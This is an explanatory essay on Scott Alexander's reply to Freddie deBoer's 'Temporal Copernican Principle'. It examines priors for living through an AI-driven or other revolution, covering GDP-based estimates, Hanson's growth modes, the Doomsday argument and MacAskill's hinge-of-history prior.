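# Scott Alexander's reply to Freddie deBoer on whether we should doubt that we live in a special time

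## What is the Temporal Copernican Principle?

The Temporal Copernican Principle is the rule of thumb that you should assume you do not live in a particularly important period, and be very sceptical of anyone who tells you that you do. Freddie deBoer, an American essayist, proposed it in a 2024 newsletter post, *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, as a check on predictions about artificial intelligence. He regards most talk of an AI revolution as hype, and he accused Scott Alexander, among others, of breaking the rule. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that the rule rests on a mistake about how important events are distributed over time.

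The dispute began with a warning about AI in *Nexus*, a new book by Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. *Is now the most exciting point in human history?* (Ball, 2024), a review of the book, summarizes Harari's claim that computers now process information beyond human capabilities, which puts us on a precipice nobody has faced before. In The Atlantic's *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), the historian Daniel Immerwahr complained that Harari offers no specific solutions to the dangers he describes. DeBoer started from Immerwahr's essay, which he found too mild. He called Harari a charlatan who keeps announcing enormous, imminent changes in terms too vague for anyone to prove him wrong.

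Alexander sent his reply to subscribers on 10 September 2024, according to the copy that Clark (2024) forwarded to a discussion list in *Fwd*. The Manila Times (2024) gives the same publication date for *Nexus*. DeBoer's post had appeared shortly before Alexander's reply. Afterward, deBoer restated his case in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* without conceding any points.

### Priors, base rates and reference classes

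A reader who commented under deBoer's post used the example of a flight, which helps explain the terms. About one departure in ten million ends with the loss of the aircraft. This is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a set of cases that people have counted. A passenger who knows nothing else about her flight can take one in ten million as her prior, the probability she gives to a crash before she looks at any evidence about this particular plane. Her reference class is the set of cases that number comes from, here all departures. If she had picked another class, such as flights in thunderstorms or flights on this model of aircraft, she would have started from a different prior.

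In the reader's version, a wing then comes off the plane. One in ten million was a good prior for a crash, but it is now nearly useless to her.

DeBoer wants a prior for the claim "I live at a special time". He has no equivalent of the crash statistics, because there is only one human history to observe, so he uses an idea from astronomy to estimate the prior.

### From space to time

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that our position in the universe is not privileged. It is named after Copernicus, who moved the Earth out of the centre. As Holz explains in *Casting aside Copernicus*, a random observer elsewhere should see the same universe that we do. The standard model of cosmology meets this condition in space at large scales, since observers elsewhere at this moment also see a smooth distribution of galaxies.

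DeBoer writes that people believed the Earth was central partly for religious reasons, but also because each of us understands everything through our own consciousness, so we are always in the foreground of our own picture. The Copernican principle corrects for this tendency. He thinks we make the same mistake about time and should correct it in the same way. He knows that the cosmologists' principle already has a temporal side, but he wants a version for human history, on a human timescale.

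Observations support the Copernican principle in space, since astronomers find much the same thing in every direction. History is less uniform. People foraged in nearly every century of the past 250,000 years, farming came late, and factories and antibiotics appeared only at the very end. Temporal Copernicanism was also contested before deBoer used it. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) criticises several lines of scientific research for assuming, without much thought, that we are typical in time. It takes the radical position that typicality can never be well defined in time, although it can in space. On this view, "typical" has no clear meaning until somebody fixes a context, such as the lifetime of the Sun, so the argument doesn't show that we are atypical either. DeBoer uses the whole existence of the human species as his context, and his number depends heavily on that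 choice.

### The arithmetic

DeBoer estimates that modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, give or take 50,000. He conservatively assumes they will last another 50,000, for a total of 300,000. He then asks how likely it is that Harari's lifetime, which with luck will be 100 years, overlaps with the most important period in human existence. He puts the lifetime's share of the total at 0.33% and asks whether it isn't a very bad assumption that this period is the special one.

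DeBoer's share is ten times too high. As Alexander noted in passing, 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, or one in 3,000. The correct figure makes deBoer's case look stronger, and so would a longer future. If humanity lasts a million years in all, the share drops to 0.01%.

DeBoer can treat a share of time as a probability only if he assumes that the important period is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 300,000 years. He never states this assumption, which gives the probability of one in 3,000. Alexander's main objection is to this assumption, and he proposes spreading events over people or over progress instead.

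The choice of reference class matters too, as the reader with the aeroplane noticed. We could start with farming, some 12,000 years ago, instead of with modern humans. If we still include the 50,000 years to come, a century is then about one part in 620. If we start with the first primates, perhaps 60 million years ago, it is about one part in 600,000. These fractions differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, and we can't work out which starting point is right from the idea that we aren't special.

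DeBoer asks both for the odds that Harari's life overlaps with the *most* important period and for the odds that it overlaps with a *particularly* important one. One in 3,000 is the answer only to the first question, and only if that period is brief. (If it lasts a century, a 100-year life has about twice the chance of overlapping with it, because the two can overlap at either end.) The answer to the second question depends on how many particularly important periods there are. With ten brief ones scattered at random, the chance of living through at least one is about 0.33%, which is the figure deBoer printed. With a hundred, it is over 3%. DeBoer gives no count, so his arithmetic doesn't settle how surprising it would be to live in one of several important periods.

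DeBoer anticipates the objection that a great many people are alive today. He agrees that there are more than at any other time, but says they are still only about 7% of all the humans who have ever existed. He uses the figure to rebut the old saying that the living outnumber the dead, which he calls wrong by orders of magnitude, though on his own number the dead outnumber the living by about thirteen to one, which is one order of magnitude. It is an odd figure for him to cite, because it is some 200 times larger than 0.033%. The aeroplane reader asked why, if 7% of all humans so far are here now, the odds that today is special shouldn't be around 7%. The two numbers do not have quite the same base, since the 7% leaves out everyone not yet born while the 300,000 years behind the 0.033% include a future. Even so, deBoer's post offers two candidate priors and no argument for preferring the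 smaller.

### Bias, and the room he leaves for exceptions

The other half of deBoer's case is that people overrate their own era because they overrate themselves. He calls this presentism and chauvinism "nearly universal and quite potent". In his later post, he makes both arguments together, saying that we are "definitionally" more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones, and that being conscious conditions us to exaggerate our own uniqueness.

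If extraordinary means rare, then most people "definitionally" live in ordinary times. But the definition doesn't specify how rare, and extraordinary times that occur in one lifetime in ten call for much less doubt than those that occur in one in 3,000. The point about bias is a reason to discount people's sense of living in a special time, because they would have that sense in any century. It doesn't establish how probable a special time is. Whether to discount forecasts based on data as well is a question for later, when the evidence is weighed.

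DeBoer writes that we could be living in a special time, but that saying so is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence and an extraordinary effort to overcome our vanity. Starting from his figure of one in 3,000, a person needs evidence about 3,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false just to reach even odds. With the misprinted 0.33%, the evidence would only need to be about 300 times more likely. Evidence is sometimes this strong, as with the wing.

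DeBoer thinks that the advances of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, mattered immensely more than anything since, and that growth has slowed in the past fifty years. Someone born in 1870 who applied his rule would have expected an unremarkable lifetime and, on deBoer's own account, would have been badly wrong. A rule of thumb can survive some failures, but his account puts a cluster of world-changing developments in the last two centuries of a very long history, which is hard to reconcile with treating every century as equally likely to hold them.

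By the end of the post, deBoer has gone well beyond general scepticism to a confident forecast. He writes that people in 25, 50 and 500 years will almost certainly not look back on the 2020s, or on the first half of this century, as a key inflection point.

### Three things "special time" can mean

DeBoer says that others besides Harari routinely violate the principle: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI may kill everyone; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Elon Musk; Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity; the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson; the political theorist Francis Fukuyama; the internet writer Clay Shirky; the journalists Matt Yglesias and Tom Friedman; Alexander; "every tech company CEO"; and many more.

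These thinkers are accused of the same error, though their views are very different. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe, Kurzweil expects something close to immortality, and Fukuyama became known for arguing that the great ideological contest of history was over. They all believe that something about the present is unusual, but that belief covers at least three different claims.

The boldest claim about our time is that it is the most important period there will ever be. It would be false if any other period, past or future, were more important, so a single greater upheaval in the year 9000 would make it false. DeBoer's subtitle is about this claim, and his one-in-3,000 figure fits it best.

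A much weaker claim is that a very large technological change is coming, on the scale of farming or industry. Such changes can happen more than once, and the next one need not be the last or the largest. DeBoer clearly means to cover this claim too, since he asks about "a particularly important period" and is most sceptical of talk of "civilization-altering, reality-overhauling change". As we saw, his arithmetic doesn't apply to this claim without a count of such changes.

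Alexander reads deBoer as also rejecting the claim that humanity may end soon, so that we should expect no "singularity, apocalypse, or any other crazy event" in our lifetimes. He credits deBoer with an argument from absurdity, that it would be strange to be right that the end was near. The original post contains no such argument. It mentions extinction only by implication, since deBoer rejects special times in general and includes Yudkowsky on his list. The arithmetic can't be used to rule out extinction, because it assumes that humans have another 50,000 years, which people who fear extinction dispute.

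Another of deBoer's commenters used the principle to argue the opposite. He wrote that no century in recorded history was uneventful and that every decade changes the world permanently. If our time is typical of recorded history, then we should expect upheaval. This is a reasonable argument for expecting large changes, but it doesn't support the idea that ours are the largest.

Anyone who reads about AI will meet the phrase "this time is different", which can mean any of the three. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes a debate centred on *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote and which foresees superhuman AI within years, and *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Which paper a reader initially leans towards depends a good deal on their prior. A reader who starts at one in 3,000 can dismiss almost any forecast of upheaval before reading it, while one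 who starts at 30%, Alexander's figure for a change on the scale of agriculture or industry within a lifetime, has to look at the evidence.

DeBoer later made a narrower claim. In 2026 he offered Alexander a bet, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. He chose economic measures because terms like "the Singularity" let people change the criteria later. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* gives the stake as $5,000. Among the conditions it lists are that US unemployment is no higher than 18% and that employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35%. The bet is about whether a very large economic disruption happens within three years. DeBoer could win it and still be living through a change as big as the Industrial Revolution, which took much longer than three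 years.

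## How does Alexander reach a prior of 30%?

Alexander starts by testing deBoer's rule against the past. If important events are spread evenly over 300,000 years, the worst ones so far should almost certainly fall outside any given person's life. Yet he thinks humanity probably came closest to annihilating itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. Alexander adds that the biggest climate shock of those 300,000 years is happening now. He jokes that these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences keep adding up", repeating a figure in which deBoer had misplaced the decimal point.

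Alexander qualifies both examples in footnotes. He calls the Toba supervolcano, which erupted some 70,000 years ago, over-rated. He says that judging the Cuban Missile Crisis worse than 1983 would only move the date from 40 years ago to 60. On climate, he admits that the Eemian shift, 130,000 years ago, was larger, but says it happened over several thousand years. In the online version, but not the one emailed to subscribers, he adds that he may be cheating by leaving "biggest climate shock" undefined, and that ours is at least the biggest of the past few millennia. This concedes a lot, because a comparison over a few millennia can't test a rule about 300,000 years.

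Russell Standish, who answered the email on a discussion list, thought both examples were wrong. He said that Toba had brought humans close to extinction and that ice ages had buried vast areas under kilometres of ice. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued about this too. One pointed out that sea level was 120 metres lower 20,000 years ago. Another replied that the world has warmed by about 0.015 degrees a year since 1974, at least three times as fast as the steepest ice-age warming on the chart under discussion. The present climate shock may therefore be the fastest, but it is not the largest.

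The nuclear example has a different weakness. Nobody died in the Petrov incident, and we know of it only because people kept records. A plague that almost reached a small band of early humans would have left no trace, so any list of near-misses will over-represent the recent past. Several readers also doubted that a nuclear war in 1983 would have killed everyone.

Alexander's underlying point still holds despite these objections. New weapons capable of an apocalypse were more likely to appear in the 20th century than in the century after 184,500 BC, and spreading the probability evenly over years can't account for that. But this doesn't give him a number, and to get one he needs to count something other than years.

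### Years, people and progress

Alexander loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord. Like deBoer, he divides one lifetime's share by the total, but he argues that what we should count depends on what causes the event.

Asteroids arrive at about the same rate whatever people are doing, so years are the right unit for estimating the chance of the biggest asteroid strike in human history. Alexander accepts deBoer's answer of 0.03% here. He says this is why most people who think about existential risk don't worry much about asteroids in the near term.

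Alexander counts people when the question is about playwrights. Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had argued that Shakespeare was unlikely to be the greatest writer ever, given how few people had been born by his time. If everyone born so far is equally likely to be the greatest playwright, a generation with 7% of those people has a 7% chance of including that playwright. Alexander notes that the chance is nearer 10% over a whole lifetime, because a lifetime overlaps with more people than are alive at any one moment. Counting people is a rough measure even for playwrights. One reader observed that a great writer also needs an education, something to write about and a demanding audience, and that Elizabethan London may have been better supplied with these than we are.

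Inventions depend on earlier inventions and on an economy rich enough to develop them. No number of additional centuries or foragers would have produced a nuclear weapon without metallurgy and physics. Alexander therefore assumes that inventions, and the dangers that follow from them, are spread evenly over "techno-economic advances". A period with a tenth of all progress then has a tenth of the chance of containing the greatest invention. This is surely closer to the truth than counting years, but it is somewhat circular, because great inventions cause much of the progress he counts. The Industrial Revolution produced most of the growth that came after it, so a high share of growth in a given century may be the effect of a past revolution rather than evidence of another.

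### How much progress fits into one life?

Alexander's first measure of progress is world GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year. By his figures, it was about $40 trillion when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, adjusted for inflation. That means $80 trillion of the $120 trillion, or about 66% of absolute growth, has happened in deBoer's lifetime.

He doesn't rely on this figure, and he uses corn yields to explain why. Suppose the Agricultural Revolution raised a yield from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor raises it from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds slightly more corn, but nobody would call it the greater advance. A logarithmic scale corrects for this by counting equal ratios as equal steps, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. On that scale, he says, deBoer's lifetime has seen about 20% of all progress.

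The 20% depends on where history starts, which Alexander doesn't specify. The share is ln(120/40) divided by ln(120/start), where "start" is the starting GDP in trillions of dollars. The numerator is 1.1, so a share of 20% requires a denominator of 5.5 and a starting GDP of about $0.5 trillion. HumanProgress puts gross world product at $0.43 trillion in 1500. Alexander's 20% is therefore a share of the growth since roughly 1500, thousands of years after the Agricultural Revolution that he goes on to count. With a starting GDP of $0.01 trillion, the share drops to about 12%.

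Few data sets reach back far enough to do better. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) begins in AD 1. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, went back much further by combining estimates of population and income per person. For the years before 1820, he estimated incomes from population growth, on the theory that people close to subsistence have more surviving children when they have more to eat. His figures are educated guesses, but What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only his series and the one begun by the economist Angus Maddison to be near best practice.

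The table redoes Alexander's calculation with De Long's figures, excluding De Long's extra allowance for new kinds of goods. It uses De Long's 1980 figure for the start of deBoer's life and applies Alexander's figure of threefold growth since then.

| Start of the count | World GDP at the start (1990 dollars) | Share of logarithmic growth in deBoer's life |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | $0.34 billion | 9% |
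| 10,000 BC | $1.4 billion | 10% |
| 3000 BC | $5.9 billion | 12% |
| AD 1 | $69 billion | 16% |
| 1500 | $218 billion | 20% |

The logarithmic measure is not very sensitive to the choice of starting date, because so little growth happened in the early millennia. The choice changes the answer by a factor of about two. In a count by years like deBoer's, moving the start from the first primates to the first farms changes the answer by a factor of nearly a thousand.

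Alexander also tries total factor productivity, the output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain, because it is the usual evidence for deBoer's claim that growth has slowed. From a chart in a paper, which he says he read by eye, he estimates that 35% of the absolute rise and 15% of the logarithmic rise came in deBoer's lifetime. Choosing a starting point is harder here, since there are no productivity statistics for the first farmers. He settles on 15% as the chance that the most exciting advance in history so far falls within deBoer's life. He called this "a conservative number" in the email but his best guess on the website.

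### From one advance to a revolution

Alexander defines the singularity as a change in the economy as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, a definition he credits to Robin Hanson, one of the economists on deBoer's list. Two such changes have happened. If each had a 15% chance of falling in a stretch of progress like deBoer's lifetime, we should expect 0.3 of them per lifetime, and Alexander puts the chance at about 30%.

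Strictly, 0.3 is the average number of revolutions per lifetime. The chance of living through at least one is slightly lower, because some people could live through two. It is 28% if we treat the two revolutions as independent events, each with a 15% chance (1 − 0.85²), and 26% if revolutions occur at random at a constant average rate (1 − e^−0.3). The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the 15% figure.

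Alexander welcomed corrections to his number. The most obvious one is to start the count before farming, since farming is one of the two cases. That lowers the share of progress within deBoer's lifetime to about 10%, and the chance of a revolution to about 19%. But deBoer had lived only a little over forty years in 2024. Someone who lives to 80, with growth at the same pace, sees nearly twice as much progress, which raises the chance to about 32%. The two corrections almost cancel, so 30% is a fair figure for a newborn but too high for the rest of deBoer's life. Alexander knew that he was blurring "lifespan" with "lifespan so far", but dismissed the difference as a factor of two or three.

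Two cases are also a very small sample. If revolutions arrive at random, the true average over the same stretch of history could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 (the 95% confidence interval). With Alexander's 15%, the chance per lifetime could then be as low as 4% or as high as 66%. He checks his estimate by noting that the Industrial Revolution was 3 or 4 lifetimes ago, which fits a rate of 0.3 per lifetime but tests it against only one gap.

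One reader questioned whether there had been only two such revolutions. Fire, the domestication of animals and writing all seemed just as important to him. Alexander answered that fire came before human history as he was defining it, and that domestication was part of agriculture. Counting writing as a third revolution would raise his estimate to 36%. The same reader pointed out that the 30% covers the next great change, whatever it is, and that a few decades ago most people would have bet on something nuclear. Alexander agreed. Without evidence about AI, the chance that AI in particular brings the revolution must be smaller than 30%.

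Another objection was that the sum stops at today. After a hundred more years of growth, deBoer's lifetime will hold a smaller share of the total, and someone else's will look special. This would be a serious problem if Alexander were claiming that ours is the greatest period of all time, but he needs only a rate of revolutions per unit of progress and the assumption that the next lifetime will bring roughly as much progress as the last. If that progress comes without a revolution, the rate should fall.

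### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, gives some support to Alexander's assumption that revolutions keep pace with logarithmic progress. Hanson took De Long's series, replaced its oldest population estimates and extended it back to two million BC. He then modeled the whole history as a combination of a few exponential growth modes, each with a fixed doubling time. In his preferred version, which has three modes, world output doubled every 224,000 years in the age of hunting and every 909 years in the age of farming. Under industry, it doubles every 6.3 years once that mode fully takes over. Each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the one before.

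Hunting lasted about two million years and farming about seven thousand, but output doubled 8.9 times during the first and 7.6 times during the second, so measured in doublings, as on a logarithmic scale, they were about equally long. If this pattern is real, revolutions don't arrive at random, and our chance of seeing one depends on how many times output has doubled since the last. Hanson calculated that output had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry, so the next growth mode was overdue. The two earlier cases implied dates of 1976 and 1996, and other ways of counting gave him 2067, 2075 and 2120. He concluded that a new mode was very likely within a century, perhaps with output doubling every two weeks, so Alexander's 30% looks low on this model.

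There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the model. It put industry's full takeover around 2020, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, while HumanProgress puts growth since 1900 at slightly above 3% a year, or a doubling about every 23 years. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the takeover date moved to about 2060, and he judged the model's timing less reliable than its growth rates. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he also concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are pretty poor.

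The same history may not contain separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that growth could have accelerated continuously. In that case, the "two revolutions" are parts of one smooth curve, and Alexander has no separate events to count. Hanson's definition also requires a new mode to speed up growth enormously. The internet, which several readers proposed as a third revolution, doesn't qualify, because growth has been roughly constant since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

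### DeBoer's reply

DeBoer first replied in the comments under Alexander's post. He did not address the numbers, but offered to bet "every dime I have" that Alexander would live out his life in a world almost exactly like this one. Alexander told deBoer to dispute the mathematics or correct his own before going back to psychoanalysis.

In his follow-up essay, deBoer responds to one of the numbers, the productivity figures. He grants them for the sake of argument but says they miss the point. He argues that if progress has slowed since about 1970, it may slow further, which makes a "simple exponential climb" into a godlike future hard to believe. He relies mainly on *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which the economist Robert J. Gordon examines the American economy sector by sector and divides its history at 1970.

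DeBoer illustrates the point with two time travellers. An American in 1910 very likely uses an outhouse and draws water from a well. He has no electricity at home and travels by horse and cart. About 15% of infants die in their first year. Move him to 1960 and he finds plumbing, electric light and refrigerators in most homes, a car in over 80% of households, television in over 85%, and infant mortality down to 2.6%. A traveller from 1960 to 2010 finds better versions of what she already had. Car ownership has risen to 90%, and infant mortality has fallen from 2.6% to 0.6%. DeBoer doesn't deny that these later gains matter, but he thinks they are far smaller than the earlier ones.

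Recent health gains are smaller when measured in lives saved. As a ratio, though, infant mortality fell almost sixfold in the first half-century and more than fourfold in the second, which is much less of a slowdown. As with Alexander's bushels of corn, the result depends on whether we measure absolute or relative change. Absolute numbers make recent GDP growth look huge but recent health gains look small. The travellers also judge progress by what mattered in 1910, such as bringing electricity to homes, which a country can do only once. DeBoer acknowledges this limit when he mentions "ceiling effects".

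Gordon describes an American slowdown that doesn't appear in De Long's world totals, which grew by about 2.6% a year from 1875 to 1970 and 3.4% a year from 1970 to 2000. Much of that later growth came from larger populations and from poorer countries adopting older inventions, so it doesn't refute deBoer about the frontier of technology. But if he is right and the next lifetime brings only half as much progress as the last, the expected number of revolutions falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The chance of at least one falls to 14%, which is still about 400 times deBoer's 0.033%. Progress would have to stop almost completely to bring Alexander's estimate down to deBoer's. Alexander's calculation doesn't require endless exponential growth, and a slowdown may not last. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, though it allows that this one could be different.

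DeBoer's other argument, made in a single sentence, is that by this reasoning someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to believe in extraordinary times as we do. The argument is better than Alexander's defenders might expect, as De Long's series shows. Counting from 10,000 BC, a forty-year-old in 1815 had lived through about 4% of all logarithmic growth up to then, one in 1865 about 5%, and one in 1915 nearly 10%, compared with 10% for deBoer. Counting from 1500, which is roughly the start behind Alexander's 20%, the earlier figures are 22%, 22% and 29%, compared with 20% for deBoer. So if we start counting about where Alexander does, people in those decades had at least as much cause as we do.

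Alexander can accept this without giving up his 30%. Someone in the 1810s who expected a revolution was already living through one. By Alexander's count, a person in the 1910s who expected another on the scale of farming would have been wrong, but that is the more likely outcome when the chance is 30%. The prior gives him no reason to rank our time above theirs, though, and deBoer is right that he seems to rank it higher.

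In the comments, Alexander came close to conceding as much. He wrote that if importance keeps rising, every generation is the most important so far, so it is no surprise that ours is, but it would be more surprising if ours were still the most important once all future generations were counted. He thought it might not be, even if humanity were wiped out in our lifetime, because from the perspective of AD 100,000 that might matter less than super-robots wiping out the robots in AD 10,000.

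## What does anthropic reasoning say about living at a special time?

Alexander accuses deBoer of "re-inventing anthropic reasoning" and making mistakes that a sophomore philosophy student would know to avoid. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is a particular observer at a particular place and time. The charge of reinvention is fair, because the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already applied the Copernican principle to time in a 1993 paper in *Nature*, and retold the argument for a wider public in *A grim reckoning* (1997). But Alexander also says that anthropic reasoning, done properly, gives no argument against a singularity, whereas Gott thought it gave a rather strong one.

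### The 7% argument

Alexander finds the chance of an apocalypse harder to estimate than the chance of a revolution, since there are no past cases to count. He starts with how surprising an apocalypse would be. If the world ended tomorrow, the people alive today, who are 7% of all humans who have ever lived, would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. He compares that 7% chance to the chance of being born in North America, which nobody finds absurd.

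Alexander then admits that the 7% measures how surprised the last generation should be to find itself last, whereas he wants the chance that ours is the last. The two differ because the end could be millions of years and trillions of people away. If ten trillion people live in all, and the final generation has ten billion, only 0.1% of humans ever see the end. To turn the 7% into a forecast, he needs an estimate of how long human history is likely to last. He suspects that the Doomsday argument could supply one, but isn't sure of the details. In a footnote, he adds that his own attempts sometimes gave figures higher than 7%, and that he doesn't trust them.

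### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but didn't publish it, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The philosopher John Leslie set it out clearly in print in 1989, and Gott found it independently.

The anthropic argument rests on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption: you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who ever actually exist. About 117 billion humans have been born so far. If there are 200 billion in total, past and future, we are near the middle of the birth order. If there are 200 trillion, we are in the first 0.1%, which is an unlikely place for a random person to be. Our position is therefore evidence for the smaller total.

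Gott turned this into a rule of thumb while looking at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The wall was eight years old, and he had no special reason to be visiting near its beginning or its end. He estimated a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, which is one-third to three times its age at the time. It came down 20 years later. For 95% confidence, the range is 1/39 to 39 times the current age. Gott used this range to estimate that our species, at 200,000 years old, would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

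We can use the same reasoning to answer the question Alexander left open. Suppose *n* people have been born so far, and we are equally likely to be at any fraction of the way through all human births. Fewer than *X* people will follow us only if we are already more than *n*/(*n* + *X*) of the way through, which has a probability of *X*/(*n* + *X*). With 117 billion births so far and 10 billion in the next lifetime, that is 10/127, or about 8%. If we count calendar years instead of births, with 250,000 to 300,000 years behind us and *X* set to the next century, the same formula gives 0.03% to 0.04%, almost the same as deBoer's figure.

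The 10 billion figure holds up well. Life expectancy worldwide was 73.3 years in 2024, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages*. The world can expect about 137 million births a year until 2050, based on projections in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* Multiplying the two gives about 10 billion.

The 117 billion is much less certain. PRB, which also produced this figure, assumed that people lived only about ten years on average for most of history, so each generation needed an enormous number of births. *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) found no documented population with a life expectancy that low over a sustained period, assumed 24 years for farming peoples, and arrived at 66 billion births. That raises the 8% to 13%. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* got 93 billion and 140 billion from two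 methods, which would give 10% and 7%. All of these counts give an answer somewhere near a tenth, so Alexander's tentative "maybe 7%" was a reasonable guess.

But the 8% depends on an unstated prior. The formula assumes that, before considering your place in line, you think the total number of humans is as likely to be in the hundreds of billions as in the trillions, the tens of trillions, and so on. Most people know things that would change this prior. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has explosives in his truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to predict Stonehenge's future from its age.

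Leslie's version of the argument makes the prior explicit. In Bostrom's illustration of it, you start out 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion humans in total and give only 5% to 200 billion. Your birth rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion, so taking it into account should make you 98% confident of the smaller total. The odds shift by a factor of a thousand whatever your prior, so your final probability still depends on where you started. *Doomsday* (2020) objects to treating our moment as a random draw at all. We can calculate a typical location in space when we have the whole distribution, but for time we have records only of the past.

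### How the self-indication assumption cancels it

Many philosophers think the Doomsday argument should count your existence as evidence, as well as your early birth rank. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. A world with 200 trillion people has a thousand times as many chances to include you as a world with 200 billion, so your existence multiplies the odds of the larger world by a thousand. Your early birth rank divides them by a thousand, which returns the probability to the original 5%.

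The 8% figure doesn't hold under the self-indication assumption either. If we keep the figure's hidden prior but assume that there can't be more than 200 trillion humans in all, the chance that fewer than 10 billion more people will be born falls to about 1%. If the ceiling is a trillion trillion, the chance is 0.3%. The result now depends on the ceiling, which we can't determine from our place in history.

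The self-indication assumption has an awkward consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrated with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and they are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Few people agree with him. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, replies that the philosopher also knows he occupies one particular spot in the universe, and that a random observer is a trillion times less likely to be in that spot if the theory with more observers is true, which cancels that theory's advantage. Mogensen calls an earlier form of this reply only partially convincing. Bostrom accepts neither the self-indication assumption nor, in the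 end, the Doomsday argument, though he says nobody had refuted the argument when he wrote.

### Does it count against a singularity?

Alexander writes sarcastically that hundreds of academics have worked on anthropics without noticing that it disproves transhumanism, the hope that technology will let us surpass human limits. At least one of them, Gott, had made a similar argument. He argues that if computers or genetic engineering were to give us intelligent successors and a billion-year future, nearly all observers would live after the breakthrough. You should then expect to be one of them, so he asks, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" By the same reasoning, he puts our chance of colonising the galaxy at about one in a billion.

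This argument counts against a future with vastly more observers. It doesn't count against a singularity in Hanson's sense, which could happen without adding many minds, or could kill everyone. It also fails if machines don't count as observers, or if we accept the self-indication assumption. So Alexander is right about the singularity as he defines it. But when he extends the claim to "any other transhumanist idea", he takes a side in a dispute philosophers haven't settled.

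However, Gott's argument, the best-known attempt to apply the Copernican principle to time, does not help deBoer much. Gott points out that most people are born in populous centuries, which produce more discoveries because there are more people to make them. A random human should therefore expect to live in an age of interesting discoveries, which is what deBoer says we should doubt.

DeBoer's premise can also support a gloomier conclusion than he wants. Mogensen grants that you are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. He then supposes that our generation can affect whether humanity survives a dangerous few centuries, as several philosophers believe. If humanity survives, trillions of less important people will follow us, which would put us among the most important 0.01% of people. If it dies out soon, we are only in the top 10%, which is much less of a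 coincidence. Our apparent importance is therefore evidence that humanity will end early. With his illustrative numbers, a 5% chance of near-term extinction again becomes 98%.

Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption can't cancel this shift, because our location in space and time already cancels its effect. He leans toward deciding that we have almost no power over the long-run future, rather than simply accepting the conclusion.

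### MacAskill's prior of one in *n*

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, has made a more careful case than deBoer's for doubting that we live at a special time. His 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, argues against the hinge of history hypothesis, which claims that we live at the most influential time there will ever be. He named the hypothesis after a phrase used by the philosopher Derek Parfit.

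"Influential" has a technical meaning here. If an altruist whose main concern is the very long-run future could give money to a like-minded person at any point in history, to spend directly and not invest, the most influential time is the one where the money would do the most good. An eventful century isn't necessarily an influential one. MacAskill says the 20th century could have been a bigger deal than the 17th, yet one altruist might have achieved more in the 17th, when there were a fifth as many people.

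MacAskill uses the self-sampling assumption to derive a prior: if civilisation lasts *n* centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/*n*. DeBoer's one in 3,000 is this rule with *n* set to 3,000. MacAskill uses a much larger *n*. He allows a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, until the last stars have formed, which gives an expected million centuries. Because later centuries may have fewer people, he counts only the first tenth and gets one in 100,000. He calls the argument very rough.

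MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, calculated the prior by counting people instead of centuries. Your prior chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to influence. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

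### Ord's declining prior

Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post. Alexander credits Ord without saying where Ord made his argument. This comment is probably the source, because in it Ord moves from counting years to counting lives, as Alexander does, but nothing confirms it. Ord doesn't count technological progress there, so Alexander's third measure must have come from somewhere else.

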